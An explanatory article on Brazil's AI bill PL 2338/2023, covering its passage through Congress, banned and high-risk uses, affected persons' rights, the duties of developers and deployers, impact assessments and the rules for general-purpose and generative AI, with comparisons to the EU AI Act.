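# Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023: risk tiers, rights, duties and enforcement

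## What the bill covers and which uses it bans or treats as high risk

PL 2338/2023 is a bill that would create a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, must also vote on it before it can become law. Like the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the bill sorts AI by risk. It bans a few "excessive risk" uses and allows "high risk" uses subject to extra duties.

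The bill began with a committee of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022 to draft it. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, filed the bill on 3 May 2023. That August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the bills linked to the jurists' final report, according to a 2024 report by the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. A rapporteur drafts the report and amended text that a committee or house votes on. Gomes rewrote the bill's text several times before the committee approved it on 5 December 2024.

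The plenary vote five days later was symbolic, with no count of individual votes. The news site Congresso em Foco named three senators who objected, but the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), names four: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Chamber missed target dates of 19 and 27 May 2026 for a vote. In June, the report by its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted talks with the Senate before a vote. By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia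 fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026). The Chamber was still considering the bill in October 2026.

### Scope and definitions

The Senate-approved text defines an AI system much as the EU does, as a machine-based system that infers from the data it receives how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. Senator Rogério Carvalho proposed limiting this to models too complex for anyone to analyse. Gomes rejected the idea in *Complementação de Voto*, a statement of 28 November 2024, because it could narrow the law too much. Systems whose workings are easy to follow can therefore still be covered.

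The bill places duties on three kinds of "AI agent". A developer builds an AI system or has it built. A distributor makes the system available for someone else to operate, and a deployer uses it in their own activity. For instance, a bank that buys a recruitment tool is a deployer, and the company that wrote the tool is its developer. The job applicant is an affected person, meaning someone the system affects, whether or not they use it. Groups can also be affected persons.

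Article 1 takes several things out of the law:

- use by an individual for private, non-economic purposes, which Gomes extended to general-purpose and generative systems;
- systems that someone develops and uses solely for national defence;
- research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except testing in real conditions;
- services that only store or carry the data that AI systems use.

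The exemption for testing therefore covers a laboratory trial of a face-matching program but not a trial on passengers in a railway station. The defence exemption has no conditions. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) asks deputies to add due process and the bill's own principles as conditions, on the model of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018.

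### The banned uses

Article 13 prohibits the "development, implementation and use" of certain systems. An earlier draft covered only implementation and use. The addition of development is hard to reconcile with article 1, which exempts research and development before release. A company caught building a banned system that it had not yet released could invoke that exemption, and a court would have to decide which provision prevails.

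Four of the bans apply to systems "with the purpose of" doing something:

- instigating or inducing people's behaviour in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights, their own or other people's;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a person or group to induce behaviour that causes such harm;
- assessing personality traits, characteristics or past behaviour, criminal or not, to estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime or reoffend;
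- enabling or facilitating the creation or spread of material that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of children.

Article 13 words its ban on tools that generate child abuse material in terms of purpose. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), a briefing for deputies by a coalition of more than 50 civil-society organisations, argues that intention is hard to prove and that the clause permits such a tool so long as nobody created it for that purpose. The rapporteur, Gomes, wrote in November 2024 that the ban would apply regardless of the AI agent's intention, but the wording of article 13 does not achieve this. A separate paragraph requires developers to take measures against the use of their systems for banned ends, which covers part of the gap but is weaker than a ban on the tool.

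Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans manipulation. It covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so it does not require intent. It is narrower than the Brazilian ban in other ways, because it requires manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques and significant harm. Brazil's ban on crime prediction looks wider than the EU's, which prohibits predictions about a person based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. The Senate text has no "solely" and also covers groups. The EU list adopted in 2024 had no separate ban on systems that produce child abuse material.

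Article 13 also forbids social scoring, but only by public authorities. The ban covers ranking people by social behaviour or personality through a universal score that governs access to goods, services and public policies, when this is "illegitimate or disproportionate". The EU's ban on social scoring also applies to private bodies.

Autonomous weapons are the most obvious difference between the two lists, since the EU AI Act does not ban them and excludes military uses from its scope altogether. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups had called an early Senate draft surprisingly permissive on the subject, but the approved text lists autonomous weapons systems among the prohibitions. The exemption for national defence still applies, however, so a weapon that the armed forces develop and use only for defence would seem to fall outside the whole law, including this ban. The ban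 would then apply mainly to police forces and private actors.

The EU prohibits some practices that article 13 does not mention. These include building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or cameras, and sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinion. The EU also bans emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

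### Live facial recognition and its exceptions

The last prohibition concerns remote biometric identification in real time in places open to the public. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Article 13 allows it in four situations:

- **Criminal evidence.** A judge must authorise the use beforehand, with reasons. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in an offence and no other way to obtain the proof, and the offence must not be a minor one.
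- **Victims, missing people and threats to life.** Police may search for victims of crime and missing persons, or act where there is a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical integrity.
- **Crimes in progress.** The crime must carry a prison sentence of more than two years, and police must inform a judge immediately.
- **Fugitives and warrants.** Police may recapture defendants who have escaped, and carry out arrest warrants and restrictive measures that a court has ordered.

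Any use under these exceptions must be proportionate and strictly necessary to the public interest, and a public official must review the system's match. Only the exception for criminal evidence requires a judge's permission in advance.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants all four exceptions removed. It argues that they undermine the ban by legalising much of what Brazilian police already do, and it cites mistaken matches, including the case of a man whom police detained in a football stadium. It also complains of a "normative limbo" because the text does not assign the permitted uses a risk level or specify which governance rules apply to them.

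The objection about existing practice is strong. A camera has to scan everybody in a crowd to find one person with an outstanding warrant, and the warrant exception sets no minimum seriousness for the offence. A police force could therefore use that exception alone to justify a permanent network. The best reply is that the bill requires strict necessity, which a court might read as ruling out permanent scanning, but the wording does not force a court to read it that way.

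Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed Amendment 131, which would have deleted the biometric ban and its safeguards. Gomes rejected it, arguing that remote identification produces false positives and false negatives, especially for marginalised groups. That is a good reason for a ban, but the same errors occur when police use remote identification under one of the exceptions. Senator Mara Gabrilli asked for another exception for monitoring patients, but the approved article does not include it.

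The EU's ban also has exceptions, but it restricts police more tightly. They may use the technology to search for suspects only for listed serious offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, where police must request it within 24 hours. The Brazilian wording is stricter for everyone else, because the EU ban covers only law enforcement and article 13 has no such limit. A shop that identified its customers by live facial recognition would therefore break article 13. However, the coalition's own redraft adds the words "for purposes of public security", which, read literally, would allow the shop's use.

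### The high-risk list

The bill allows high-risk systems but requires an impact assessment and gives individuals stronger rights. Article 14 defines these systems by purpose and context, taking into account how likely and how severe the harm is. Brasil de Fato (2024), reporting on the Senate vote, named autonomous vehicles, water and power supply, and policing among the listed uses. Under article 6 of the EU's AI Act, a system can be high risk because it is part of a product that needs outside safety checks under EU product law, or because its use appears in Annex III.

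| Area | High-risk use in the Senate text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety devices in traffic control, water and electricity | Similar |
| Education | Deciding factor in admissions or academic progress; monitoring of students | Similar; names cheating detection in tests |
| Work | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, evaluation | Similar |
| Essential services | Eligibility for essential public and private services, including welfare | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance |
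| Emergencies | Ranking of calls for firefighters or medical help | Similar |
| Justice | Help for judges in establishing facts and applying law | Similar; adds systems meant to influence elections |
| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Left to vehicle safety law |
| Health | Help with diagnosis and medical procedures | Mostly through medical device law |
| Crime analysis | Police searches of large datasets for behavioural patterns and profiles | In the 2021 proposal, absent from the final Annex III |
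| Investigations | Weighing evidence; predicting offences from profiles | Similar, within the limits of the article 5 ban |
| Biometrics | Emotion recognition | Emotion recognition, remote identification, sorting by sensitive traits |
| Borders | Assessing who may enter the country | Wider; includes asylum and visa applications |

Qualifiers narrow many items on the high-risk list. Vehicles count only if they pose a relevant risk to people's physical integrity, and health applications only if they pose one to physical or mental integrity. The justice item covers only systems that pose a risk to individual liberties and the democratic rule of law, and it excludes those that help courts with administrative work. Coalizão Direitos na Rede would delete that exclusion because administrative decisions can also block access to justice. Gomes limited the education item to systems that play a determining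 part in selecting or assessing students, so that it excludes support and clerical tools. More generally, a system is not high risk if it performs a narrow procedural task or serves as an intermediate tool that does not influence the decision. The EU has a similar exemption, but providers there must document why their systems qualify, and systems that profile people never do.

Human supervision alone does not take a system off the high-risk list. Another of Mecias de Jesus's amendments would have removed AI systems that courts use under human supervision, but Gomes rejected it because operators may trust a system's output too much to question it.

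The item on investigations is hard to reconcile with article 13. It permits administrative authorities to use profiles to predict whether an offence will occur or recur, classifying this as a high-risk use, but article 13 bans assessing people's characteristics and past behaviour to estimate the risk of crime. The coalition proposes moving the item to the banned list, which would at least remove the contradiction.

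### What fell off the list, and how it can change

The most contested deletion from the high-risk list came in the last days before the Senate vote. Earlier drafts had listed the large-scale automated systems that internet platforms use to select and recommend content to maximise engagement, where these threatened freedom of expression, access to information or other rights. Opposition senators, including Marcos Rogério, pressed for the removal of this item, which they saw as a way to regulate speech online. The Senate text also leaves rules on the circulation of online content, including AI moderation and recommendation, to separate legislation. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the item restored and denies that it amounts to regulating platforms. The EU's high-risk list also omits social media recommendation, but the EU regulates it under the Digital Services Act.

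The Senate text also omits credit scoring, which Pacheco's original bill listed. The coalition asks deputies to restore it because biased scores can shut people out of credit. A regulator might still cover some lending decisions under the item on essential private services, depending on how it interprets "essential". In the EU, Annex III explicitly lists the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting fraud.

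Regulators could update the list of high-risk uses without a new law. Article 15 gives them criteria, including discrimination, effects on vulnerable groups, whether the damage is reversible, and how far a system's opacity hinders oversight. Gomes removed large-scale use as a criterion at Senator Izalci Lucas's request, reasoning that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy burden. He seems to confuse the amount of training data with the number of people a system affects, since even a small model can screen millions of job applicants.

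Under article 16, the authority for each regulated industry lists what does and does not count as high risk within the purposes of article 14. The health regulator could decide, for example, that a certain kind of diagnostic aid is exempt. The authority must first allow public participation and analyze the regulatory impact. In the EU, the European Commission can amend Annex III for all industries and member states at once. Gomes presented the Brazilian method as a deliberate departure from a "precautionary" European approach, with more regulation after the fact and less in advance. The Brazilian method should adapt faster to each industry, but its rules may be inconsistent between industries.

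### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 provides for a preliminary assessment, in which a company checks its system's risk level before releasing or using it. Earlier drafts made this assessment compulsory, but it is optional in the Senate text. Carrying it out is treated as good practice, which can count in the company's favour when the authorities set penalties and can give it priority in conformity assessment procedures.

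The change came through Amendment 146, in which Senator Gabrilli proposed several adjustments, mainly for the health sector. On this point she asked only for a quicker way to accept analyses by foreign authorities. Gomes accepted the amendment in part, gave sectoral regulators precedence over the mechanism and made it voluntary. In the same statement he rejected a proposal to delete the assessment, citing its importance for categorising risk. It is difficult to see why such an important step should be optional, and the statement offers little explanation beyond a general preference for flexible regulation.

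Developers of general-purpose and generative AI must still carry out the check and identify the expected level of risk. Article 25 also requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the sectoral regulator, though it does not clearly require them to produce one.

Data Privacy Brasil and the coalition both want deputies to restore the general duty to carry out the check. Data Privacy Brasil calls the check the entry point to the impact assessment, because a company that skips it may not know that it must do the assessment. The coalition adds that a duty would not hamper research, since article 1 already exempts work before release, and that regulators could simplify or waive the check for small firms and startups. Making the check voluntary does not change a system's legal category, but it makes a company more likely to find out late that its system is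 high risk, perhaps only after someone complains.

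## Rights of affected persons and duties for high-risk systems

Article 5 of the bill gives rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk, and article 6 adds stronger rights for people affected by a high-risk system. Those who build or use high-risk systems have corresponding duties. The most demanding is to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's effects on rights and of the measures that limit harm.

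In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a CV-screening tool to a retailer, which uses it to fill jobs in its shops. The tool scores each CV, and the retailer rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading their applications. One rejected applicant writes to ask why. The software company is the developer, the retailer is the deployer and the applicant is an affected person. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and the retailer cannot use the exception for tools that do not influence the decision, because it rejects applicants based on their scores alone.

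### Rights that apply to every system

Article 5 gives people the right to know when they are interacting with AI, through information that is free and easy to understand. This right does not apply to systems that serve only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. People also have a right to privacy and data protection, mainly as the LGPD defines it, and a right to non-discrimination, under which they can demand the correction of unlawful or abusive bias.

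The retailer would therefore have to use standard, easily recognised icons to tell applicants that software screens their CVs. Article 5 does not specify when. Pacheco's original bill required the information in advance, which is more useful to applicants than finding out when they are rejected. The Brazilian right is wider than its counterpart in the EU AI Act, which requires a comparable notice mainly when people talk to a chatbot or when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

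The right to non-discrimination covers indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral criterion puts a group at a disadvantage. A hiring tool that marks down applicants for gaps in employment, for instance, may disadvantage women who stopped work to raise children. But the definition applies only if the criterion is itself "abusive or unlawful", so the applicant would have to prove more than an unequal result.

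Data Privacy Brasil wants deputies to add a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI. The LGPD already includes a right to object, but the organisation argues that it works badly in practice and that companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta now train on their users' data by default. If a software company kept a job applicant's CV to train the next version of its software, the applicant would have to rely on that existing right. The organisation also notes that the bill never defines "vulnerable group", although article 5 requires systems aimed at such groups to use language suited to their age and cognitive ability.

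Most systems have few duties beyond those described above. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) supports this graduated approach and notes that systems outside the high-risk, generative and general-purpose categories have only a few, simpler obligations.

### Explanation, contestation and human review

Article 6 lets a rejected job applicant ask for an explanation of a hiring tool's decision, recommendation or prediction, contest it, and request a review. Her right to human review is narrower because it covers only "decisions". If the tool just recommended candidates and a recruiter made the choice, she could contest the recommendation but would have no clear right to have a person re-examine it.

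The explanation must be free, use simple language, and arrive within a reasonable time. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, would set the deadlines and could create a simplified procedure, taking into account the system's complexity and the company's size.

Article 6 does not specify whether the applicant should write to the retailer or to the software company. Both must tell people how to exercise their rights, and the ANPD would issue guidelines on exercising them against each kind of agent. The retailer seems the natural choice because it made the decision. It could then ask the software company for help, since companies in the same supply chain must give each other the information and technical access they need, except for trade secrets.

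Article 86 of the EU AI Act is clearer on this point because it makes the deployer responsible for the explanation. The explanation must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The EU right is narrower in other respects, since it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the person who asks. The AI Act also contains no general right to human review. EU data protection law provides that right, but only for fully automated decisions.

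Human review is the applicant's main gain over current Brazilian law. The LGPD lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, including decisions about their professional profile. But it does not entitle them to have a person carry out that review, as Nunes explains in *O direito à revisão humana em decisões automatizadas*. Today the retailer could in principle respond to the applicant's request by running another program.

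### Limits on the stronger rights

*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, identifies two limits on the rights in article 6. One is commercial and industrial secrecy, which can restrict the explanation. The information must still be sufficient, adequate and intelligible, so the software company could probably withhold its source code, but it would struggle to justify hiding that the tool marks down people who live far from the shop. Regulations would have to define what companies may withhold.

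The other limit is technical, since companies must implement the rights "considering the state of the art", and must always take effective and proportionate measures. Gomes added this condition in November 2024, saying that the rights should extend to what is technically feasible and that companies should look for effective alternatives where implementing them is not feasible. The bill defines the state of the art as reasonable and available technical means, based on evidence and established good practice. On that definition, a developer that chose an opaque model when an interpretable one would have worked has a weak excuse for not explaining its results, though the excuse is stronger if the whole industry uses opaque models.

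Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment that went further, making the rights subject to good faith, reasonableness, technical feasibility, relevance to the context and usefulness. Gomes rejected it because he considered the existing conditions balanced. A usefulness test would have made it easy for the retailer to refuse an explanation by arguing that it would not get the applicant the job.

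Pacheco's original bill gave everyone affected by AI a right to human determination and participation in decisions. In November 2024 the rapporteur, Gomes, dropped it as a general right, arguing that explanation, contestation and review would provide the same protection for high-risk systems. They do not fully replace it, because a right to human determination puts a person in charge of the decision from the start. Under article 6, a tool can reject thousands of applicants, and a person becomes involved only for those who complain, who will probably be a minority.

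The same rewrite removed "relevant legal effects" as a test for the stronger rights, which now depend only on whether a system is classified as high risk. This is more predictable for companies, but someone who is denied a loan because of a credit score has no right to an explanation under article 6 unless the scoring system is classified as high risk, however serious the consequences.

### Duties of developers and deployers

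Article 18 divides the duties for high-risk systems by role and makes each company responsible for the phase of the system's life that it controls. Earlier drafts allocated these duties less precisely.

| Duty | Developer (the software company) | Deployer (the retailer) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records its governance measures and gives the deployer the information it needs to comply | Documents the relevant stages of the system's life cycle |
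| Testing | Tests for appropriate levels of safety | Documents tests of reliability and safety |
| Logging and monitoring | Records the system's operation so that others can assess accuracy and robustness | Checks results for accuracy, robustness and unlawful discrimination |
| Bias control | Prevents and reduces discrimination arising from the system's application | Same wording |
| Explainability | Takes technical measures and supplies information for interpreting results | Provides information for interpreting results, within its technical capacity |
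| Human supervision | Enables supervisors to understand the system and intervene | Does the same, and documents how much supervision contributed to the results |

The developer must also be open about its policies on social responsibility and sustainability. All the duties in article 18 require only "reasonable efforts", and sectoral regulators may relax or waive them. The bill does not require companies to appoint an AI officer, because Gomes accepted amendments deleting that role to leave companies free to organise themselves.

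The wording on bias leaves a gap because it covers discrimination that arises from the "application" of the system, even where it sets out the developer's duty. If the CV tool learned to prefer men from past hiring data, the software company could argue that the problem arose in training, not application. The general right to non-discrimination would still protect the applicant, but the EU AI Act is more direct because article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for possible bias.

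Article 8 requires human supervision in normal use and in misuse that a company could reasonably foresee. The people supervising must be able to understand the system, interpret its results, decide and intervene. A company may go without supervision if it proves that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then adopt effective alternatives. The retailer would have a weak case for this exemption even if it received 50,000 CVs for 200 jobs, because a recruiter could check a sample of the rejections and every disputed case.

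The bill also treats a deployer as a developer if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose, for example if the retailer starts using the CV tool to choose which existing employees to dismiss. Three amendments would have excluded a mere change of purpose from this rule. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk, which is clearly right in this example.

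The Senate text does not require a conformity assessment (a formal check that a system meets the legal requirements) before a high-risk system goes on sale. Article 34 only allows authorities to accredit bodies that carry out such assessments and to recognise those made abroad. Article 43 of the EU AI Act makes the assessment compulsory for high-risk systems. For a recruitment tool, however, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, using its own file and signed declaration.

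### Extra duties of public bodies

A city government that bought the same tool to screen candidates for temporary jobs would need a protocol that records who used the system, in which case and for what purpose. It would also have to make explanation and human review easy to obtain, and a competent official would have to carry out the review. The duties on explanation and review apply to decisions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect the person's interests. Gomes removed this test from the general rights, but it remains here.

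Public bodies must also ensure access to databases, data portability and a minimum standard for data formats, so that systems can work together. The main duties also apply to private companies that run public services, and to the legislature and courts in their administrative work. High-risk systems that public bodies have introduced by the date the law is published would have to be adapted within a reasonable period set by the ANPD.

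Article 23 requires public bodies to stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in its impact assessment. The bill contains no equivalent rule for private companies, so a retailer that discovered a serious bias it could not fix would have to rely on the bill's general duties to decide whether to stop using the system.

Public bodies must also publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems. Since article 12 makes that assessment optional, a body that never did one could claim to have nothing to publish. However, public bodies must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use biometric identification. This requirement partly answers the civil-society coalition's complaint that the permitted uses of live facial recognition have no governance rules.

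Mecias de Jesus proposed lifting the public-sector duties where they could endanger public security or hamper investigations. Gomes refused, saying the bill deals with civil law and not criminal matters. That reason is odd, since many of the bill's provisions concern policing, but his refusal means the duties still apply to the police.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

Article 25 assigns the assessment to the "developer or deployer" that introduces a high-risk system or places it on the market, according to its role in the chain. The software company clearly qualifies. The retailer's position is less certain, because it bought a finished product and put nothing on the market. However, article 25 also applies when the *use* of a system is high risk, and the bill's definition of placing on the market includes introducing a system to its users. The better reading is that both companies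 must assess their own part, though clearer wording could prevent a lawsuit over this.

Some senators wanted to exempt deployers from these duties entirely. In June 2024, Senator Laércio Oliveira's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* argued that deployers often lack developers' technical knowledge and access to information, and that imposing duties on both would create bureaucracy. As a fallback, he suggested making deployers responsible only for their own modifications. Mecias de Jesus (2024) proposed almost identical wording the next day. The committee accepted Oliveira's amendment in part, but the final text still names deployers. Oliveira is right that the retailer cannot inspect the model, but the software company does not know where the retailer will set its cut-off, who applies for its jobs or whether anyone reads the rejected CVs, and these largely determine the harm.

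The assessment must be done before the system is introduced, and for the specific context of its introduction. It must record at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce the risks and how effective those measures are. For the CV tool, that would mean comparing rejection rates between groups, describing any correction and testing whether it worked. Each company may request the information it needs from the other, subject to trade secret protection.

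Pacheco's original bill was more demanding. It set out stages of preparation, risk analysis, mitigation and monitoring, and required functionally independent assessors. Gomes recorded the partial acceptance of ten amendments from six senators to remove what he called excessive requirements. Zanatta and Rielli write that companies are free to create their own methods above the legal minimum. This freedom suits very different industries, but it also lets a developer choose the measure of fairness that makes its product look best, unless regulators set stricter criteria.

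The developer must share the assessment with the sectoral regulator, but Article 25 does not place the same duty on the deployer. Retail has no obvious regulator, so the ANPD would probably take on that role. The ANPD may also order a company to carry out an assessment, after hearing the company's side, which offers some protection against companies that never check whether their systems are high risk.

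The impact assessment continues throughout the system's life and must be updated at least whenever the system changes significantly. If the retailer found after six months that the tool was unexpectedly rejecting older applicants, it would have to tell the regulator and the software company immediately. They would then have to take the necessary measures, which may include notifying the people affected.

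The bill is unclear about who decides how often routine updates are due. Article 25 gives this power to the ANPD, which would follow guidelines from a council of regulators, but the next paragraph gives it to sectoral regulators. Data Privacy Brasil wants to remove sectoral regulators' power to regulate the assessment procedure. That would give companies one method to follow, though the health regulator probably knows better than the ANPD how often a diagnostic tool needs checking.

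**Publication and participation.** Companies must publish the assessment's conclusions, apart from trade secrets, and a public database would collect them. The rejected applicant could therefore read the conclusions about the tool but not necessarily the data behind them. The public takes part only in cases that regulators define, and regulators may simplify the process. Gomes wrote in November 2024 that participation would come afterwards. Article 25 does not itself require this order, so a regulator could ask for consultation before a system's release, when changing the design is cheaper.

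Companies that must prepare a data protection impact report under the LGPD may combine it with the algorithmic impact assessment. The LGPD report covers the processing of personal data, such as how long the retailer keeps the CVs and who can see them. The algorithmic assessment must also cover whether the scores are fair to applicants.

The nearest EU equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment in article 27 of the AI Act. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A retailer that uses AI to screen CVs does not have to do one. Brazil's assessment would cover many more private companies, and also developers, which article 27 leaves out. But article 27 is more specific about what the assessment must contain, such as how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which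 groups it may affect, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

### The dispute over workers, affected persons and benefits

The strongest complaint about the final months of drafting is that the bill lost protections for workers. Zanatta and Rielli report that Gomes removed them on 28 November 2024 at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. They included provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in preparing impact assessments, and none were restored in the Senate text. Zanatta and Rielli nevertheless welcomed the committee's final version, which they considered still protective of fundamental rights.

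Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho then proposed amendments to guarantee human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties. Gomes rejected both, along with one from Marcos Rogério that would have deleted the remaining provisions on work. He argued that the text offered minimum guarantees and that the executive branch should develop the debate. The remaining provisions are guidelines for public policy, including support for training programmes, and do not create new rights that an employee could enforce against an employer.

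Individual employees keep some protection, since AI used to evaluate or dismiss staff is high risk and article 6 therefore applies. Workers lose more as a group. If the retailer used AI to plan the closure of 40 shops, each dismissed worker could ask for an explanation, but their union would have no guaranteed role in assessing the system beforehand. EU employers must at least inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

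Industry and its allies in the Senate complained that the bill went too far, although not all of them opposed a law. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, wrote that the lack of specific legislation creates legal uncertainty. Senator Esperidião Amin, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, objected that "affected person" covers people whom a system affects only indirectly, or even benefits. He proposed limiting the term to people who suffer serious harm as a direct result.

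Amin reasonably objects to the breadth of Article 6, which does not expressly limit explanations to decisions about the person who asks. A colleague or relative of the applicant might therefore try to claim one. But his solution would defeat the purpose of the right, because the applicant would have to prove serious harm before she could find out how the tool had treated her. A better solution would be to limit the right to people who were the subject of a decision the system helped to make, as the EU does. The Senate kept the broad definition, and Senado Federal records that Amin withdrew the amendment before the vote.

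The text before the plenary required companies to record benefits to fundamental rights as well as risks in the impact assessment, and to include measures that increase positive effects. The claim in the same amendment that the assessment looked only at negative effects was therefore wrong. Even the 2023 version covered both, which CIPL (2024), a think tank on data policy, praised. Amin also wanted innovation and socio-economic benefits to count in setting a system's level of risk, but the Senate text does not include them in the assessment. The retailer may record that the tool gives overlooked candidates a fairer chance, but the money it saves on recruiters does not count because it does not benefit anyone's fundamental rights.

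## Duties for general-purpose and generative AI

The high-risk rules depend on how someone uses a system, so they are hard to apply to a model that can write code, draft contracts and answer medical questions. Articles 29 to 33 therefore place duties on the developers of such models, regardless of how customers use the models. Separate articles cover copyright and the marking of AI-generated content.

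### Definitions and the systemic-risk test

The Senate text defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases. It can perform many different tasks, including some its developer never planned for, and other companies can build it into their own products. Generative AI is a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. The large language models behind chatbots meet both definitions, but a program that only designs logos is generative without being general-purpose.

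Articles 29 and 30 refer to "general-purpose and generative" systems, which could mean systems that are both or systems that are either. The drafting history favours the wider reading. In December 2024 Gomes recorded that he had accepted an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira to extend article 30 from general-purpose systems to generative ones as well. On that reading, the duties fall as follows:

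| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Every developer of general-purpose or generative AI |
| Measures against foreseeable risks | Every developer of generative AI |
| Test records, lawful data, training-data summary, energy efficiency, technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose or generative AI with systemic risk |
| Cooperation with companies that build on the system | Developers that offer general-purpose or generative AI for others to build on |

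Systemic risk means potential adverse effects of a general-purpose or generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Gomes introduced the term in November 2024 as a "filter" for the additional duties. The definition contains no measurable threshold, such as computing power, number of users or test performance.

The developer is the first to judge whether its system poses a potential systemic risk, through a compulsory preliminary assessment, and it has an incentive to find none. A regulator would probably use Article 12 to overrule the developer, since it lets the ANPD and sectoral regulators reclassify a system after hearing the company. But that article does not mention systemic risk, so a company could dispute the power. Article 33 lets the ANPD simplify or waive duties according to risk. The ANPD could set a rough threshold by exempting small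 models, but the article does not let it add models to the stricter group.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold based on criteria such as their capabilities and number of users.

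Developers can calculate computing power in advance, although it is a crude measure because better training methods can give a smaller model the abilities of a larger one. Under the Senate text, two companies with nearly identical models could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about whether they pose a systemic risk. The Brazilian definition is also broader in that it does not require advanced capabilities. A small image generator that makes fake nude images from photographs of people could have a significant impact on fundamental rights, and so might count as a systemic risk in Brazil but not in the EU.

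Senators Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira proposed limiting the duties in these articles to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected their amendments, saying the text already applied to systems with systemic risk. Article 30 is limited to those systems, but articles 29, 31 and 32 are not.

### What developers must do

Much of article 30 closely follows wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 but that negotiators replaced in the final EU law. This helps explain why the Brazilian duties resemble, but differ from, those now in force in Europe.

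Article 30 requires a developer whose system poses systemic risk to describe the model and document the tests and analyses used to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks. The developer must also record the risks that remain after development. The article does not prescribe any particular test, and the duty applies only "as appropriate and technically viable".

Article 31 goes further in one way, by requiring every developer of generative AI to take measures to reduce foreseeable risks before commercial release. These risks include those to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression and the "integrity of information", which the bill defines as the result of an environment that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information. Senator Marcos Rogério tried to delete the article, but Gomes, who had already reworded the definition to prevent its use to justify censorship,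 kept it.

**Data governance.** Developers whose systems pose systemic risk may use only datasets collected and processed lawfully, in particular under the LGPD and the bill's copyright rules. They must also publish a summary of the training data. The EU requires a public summary from every provider of a general-purpose model and supplies a template.

**Documentation.** The same developers must provide technical documentation and clear instructions so that other companies understand how the system works. A startup that builds a legal-advice service on another company's language model needs this information to judge where the model is likely to fail.

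Article 30 requires developers to design their systems to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, following applicable standards. It sets no limit and does not require developers to publish consumption figures. EU rules are less demanding about reducing consumption, but they require providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption.

Developers of generative AI must show the authorities evidence of their risk-reduction measures on request, but only within a specific administrative proceeding, so a regulator would have to open one before examining a new model. Developers may write or join codes of good practice to demonstrate that they comply with article 30, and the ANPD would approve codes for general-purpose AI.

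Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed separate safety measures for systems that talk with users in natural language. Gomes agreed that the subject was important but wanted more study, and added only a clause under which the authorities would periodically consider whether the law needed updating. The Senate text therefore has no special safety rules for chatbots or AI companions beyond the general duties on generative AI.

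### Open-source models and models offered through an interface

Article 30 applies however a developer distributes its system, including under a free and open-source licence. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, must meet the same requirements as one that keeps them secret. The bill also provides for simplified rules for "open and free standards and formats" that are not high risk, but it is doubtful that a model's weights count as either.

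Articles 30 and 31 apply before a system becomes available "for commercial purposes", so a university that gave its model away for research could argue that neither applies. A company that released a free model to attract customers for its paid services would have a much weaker case.

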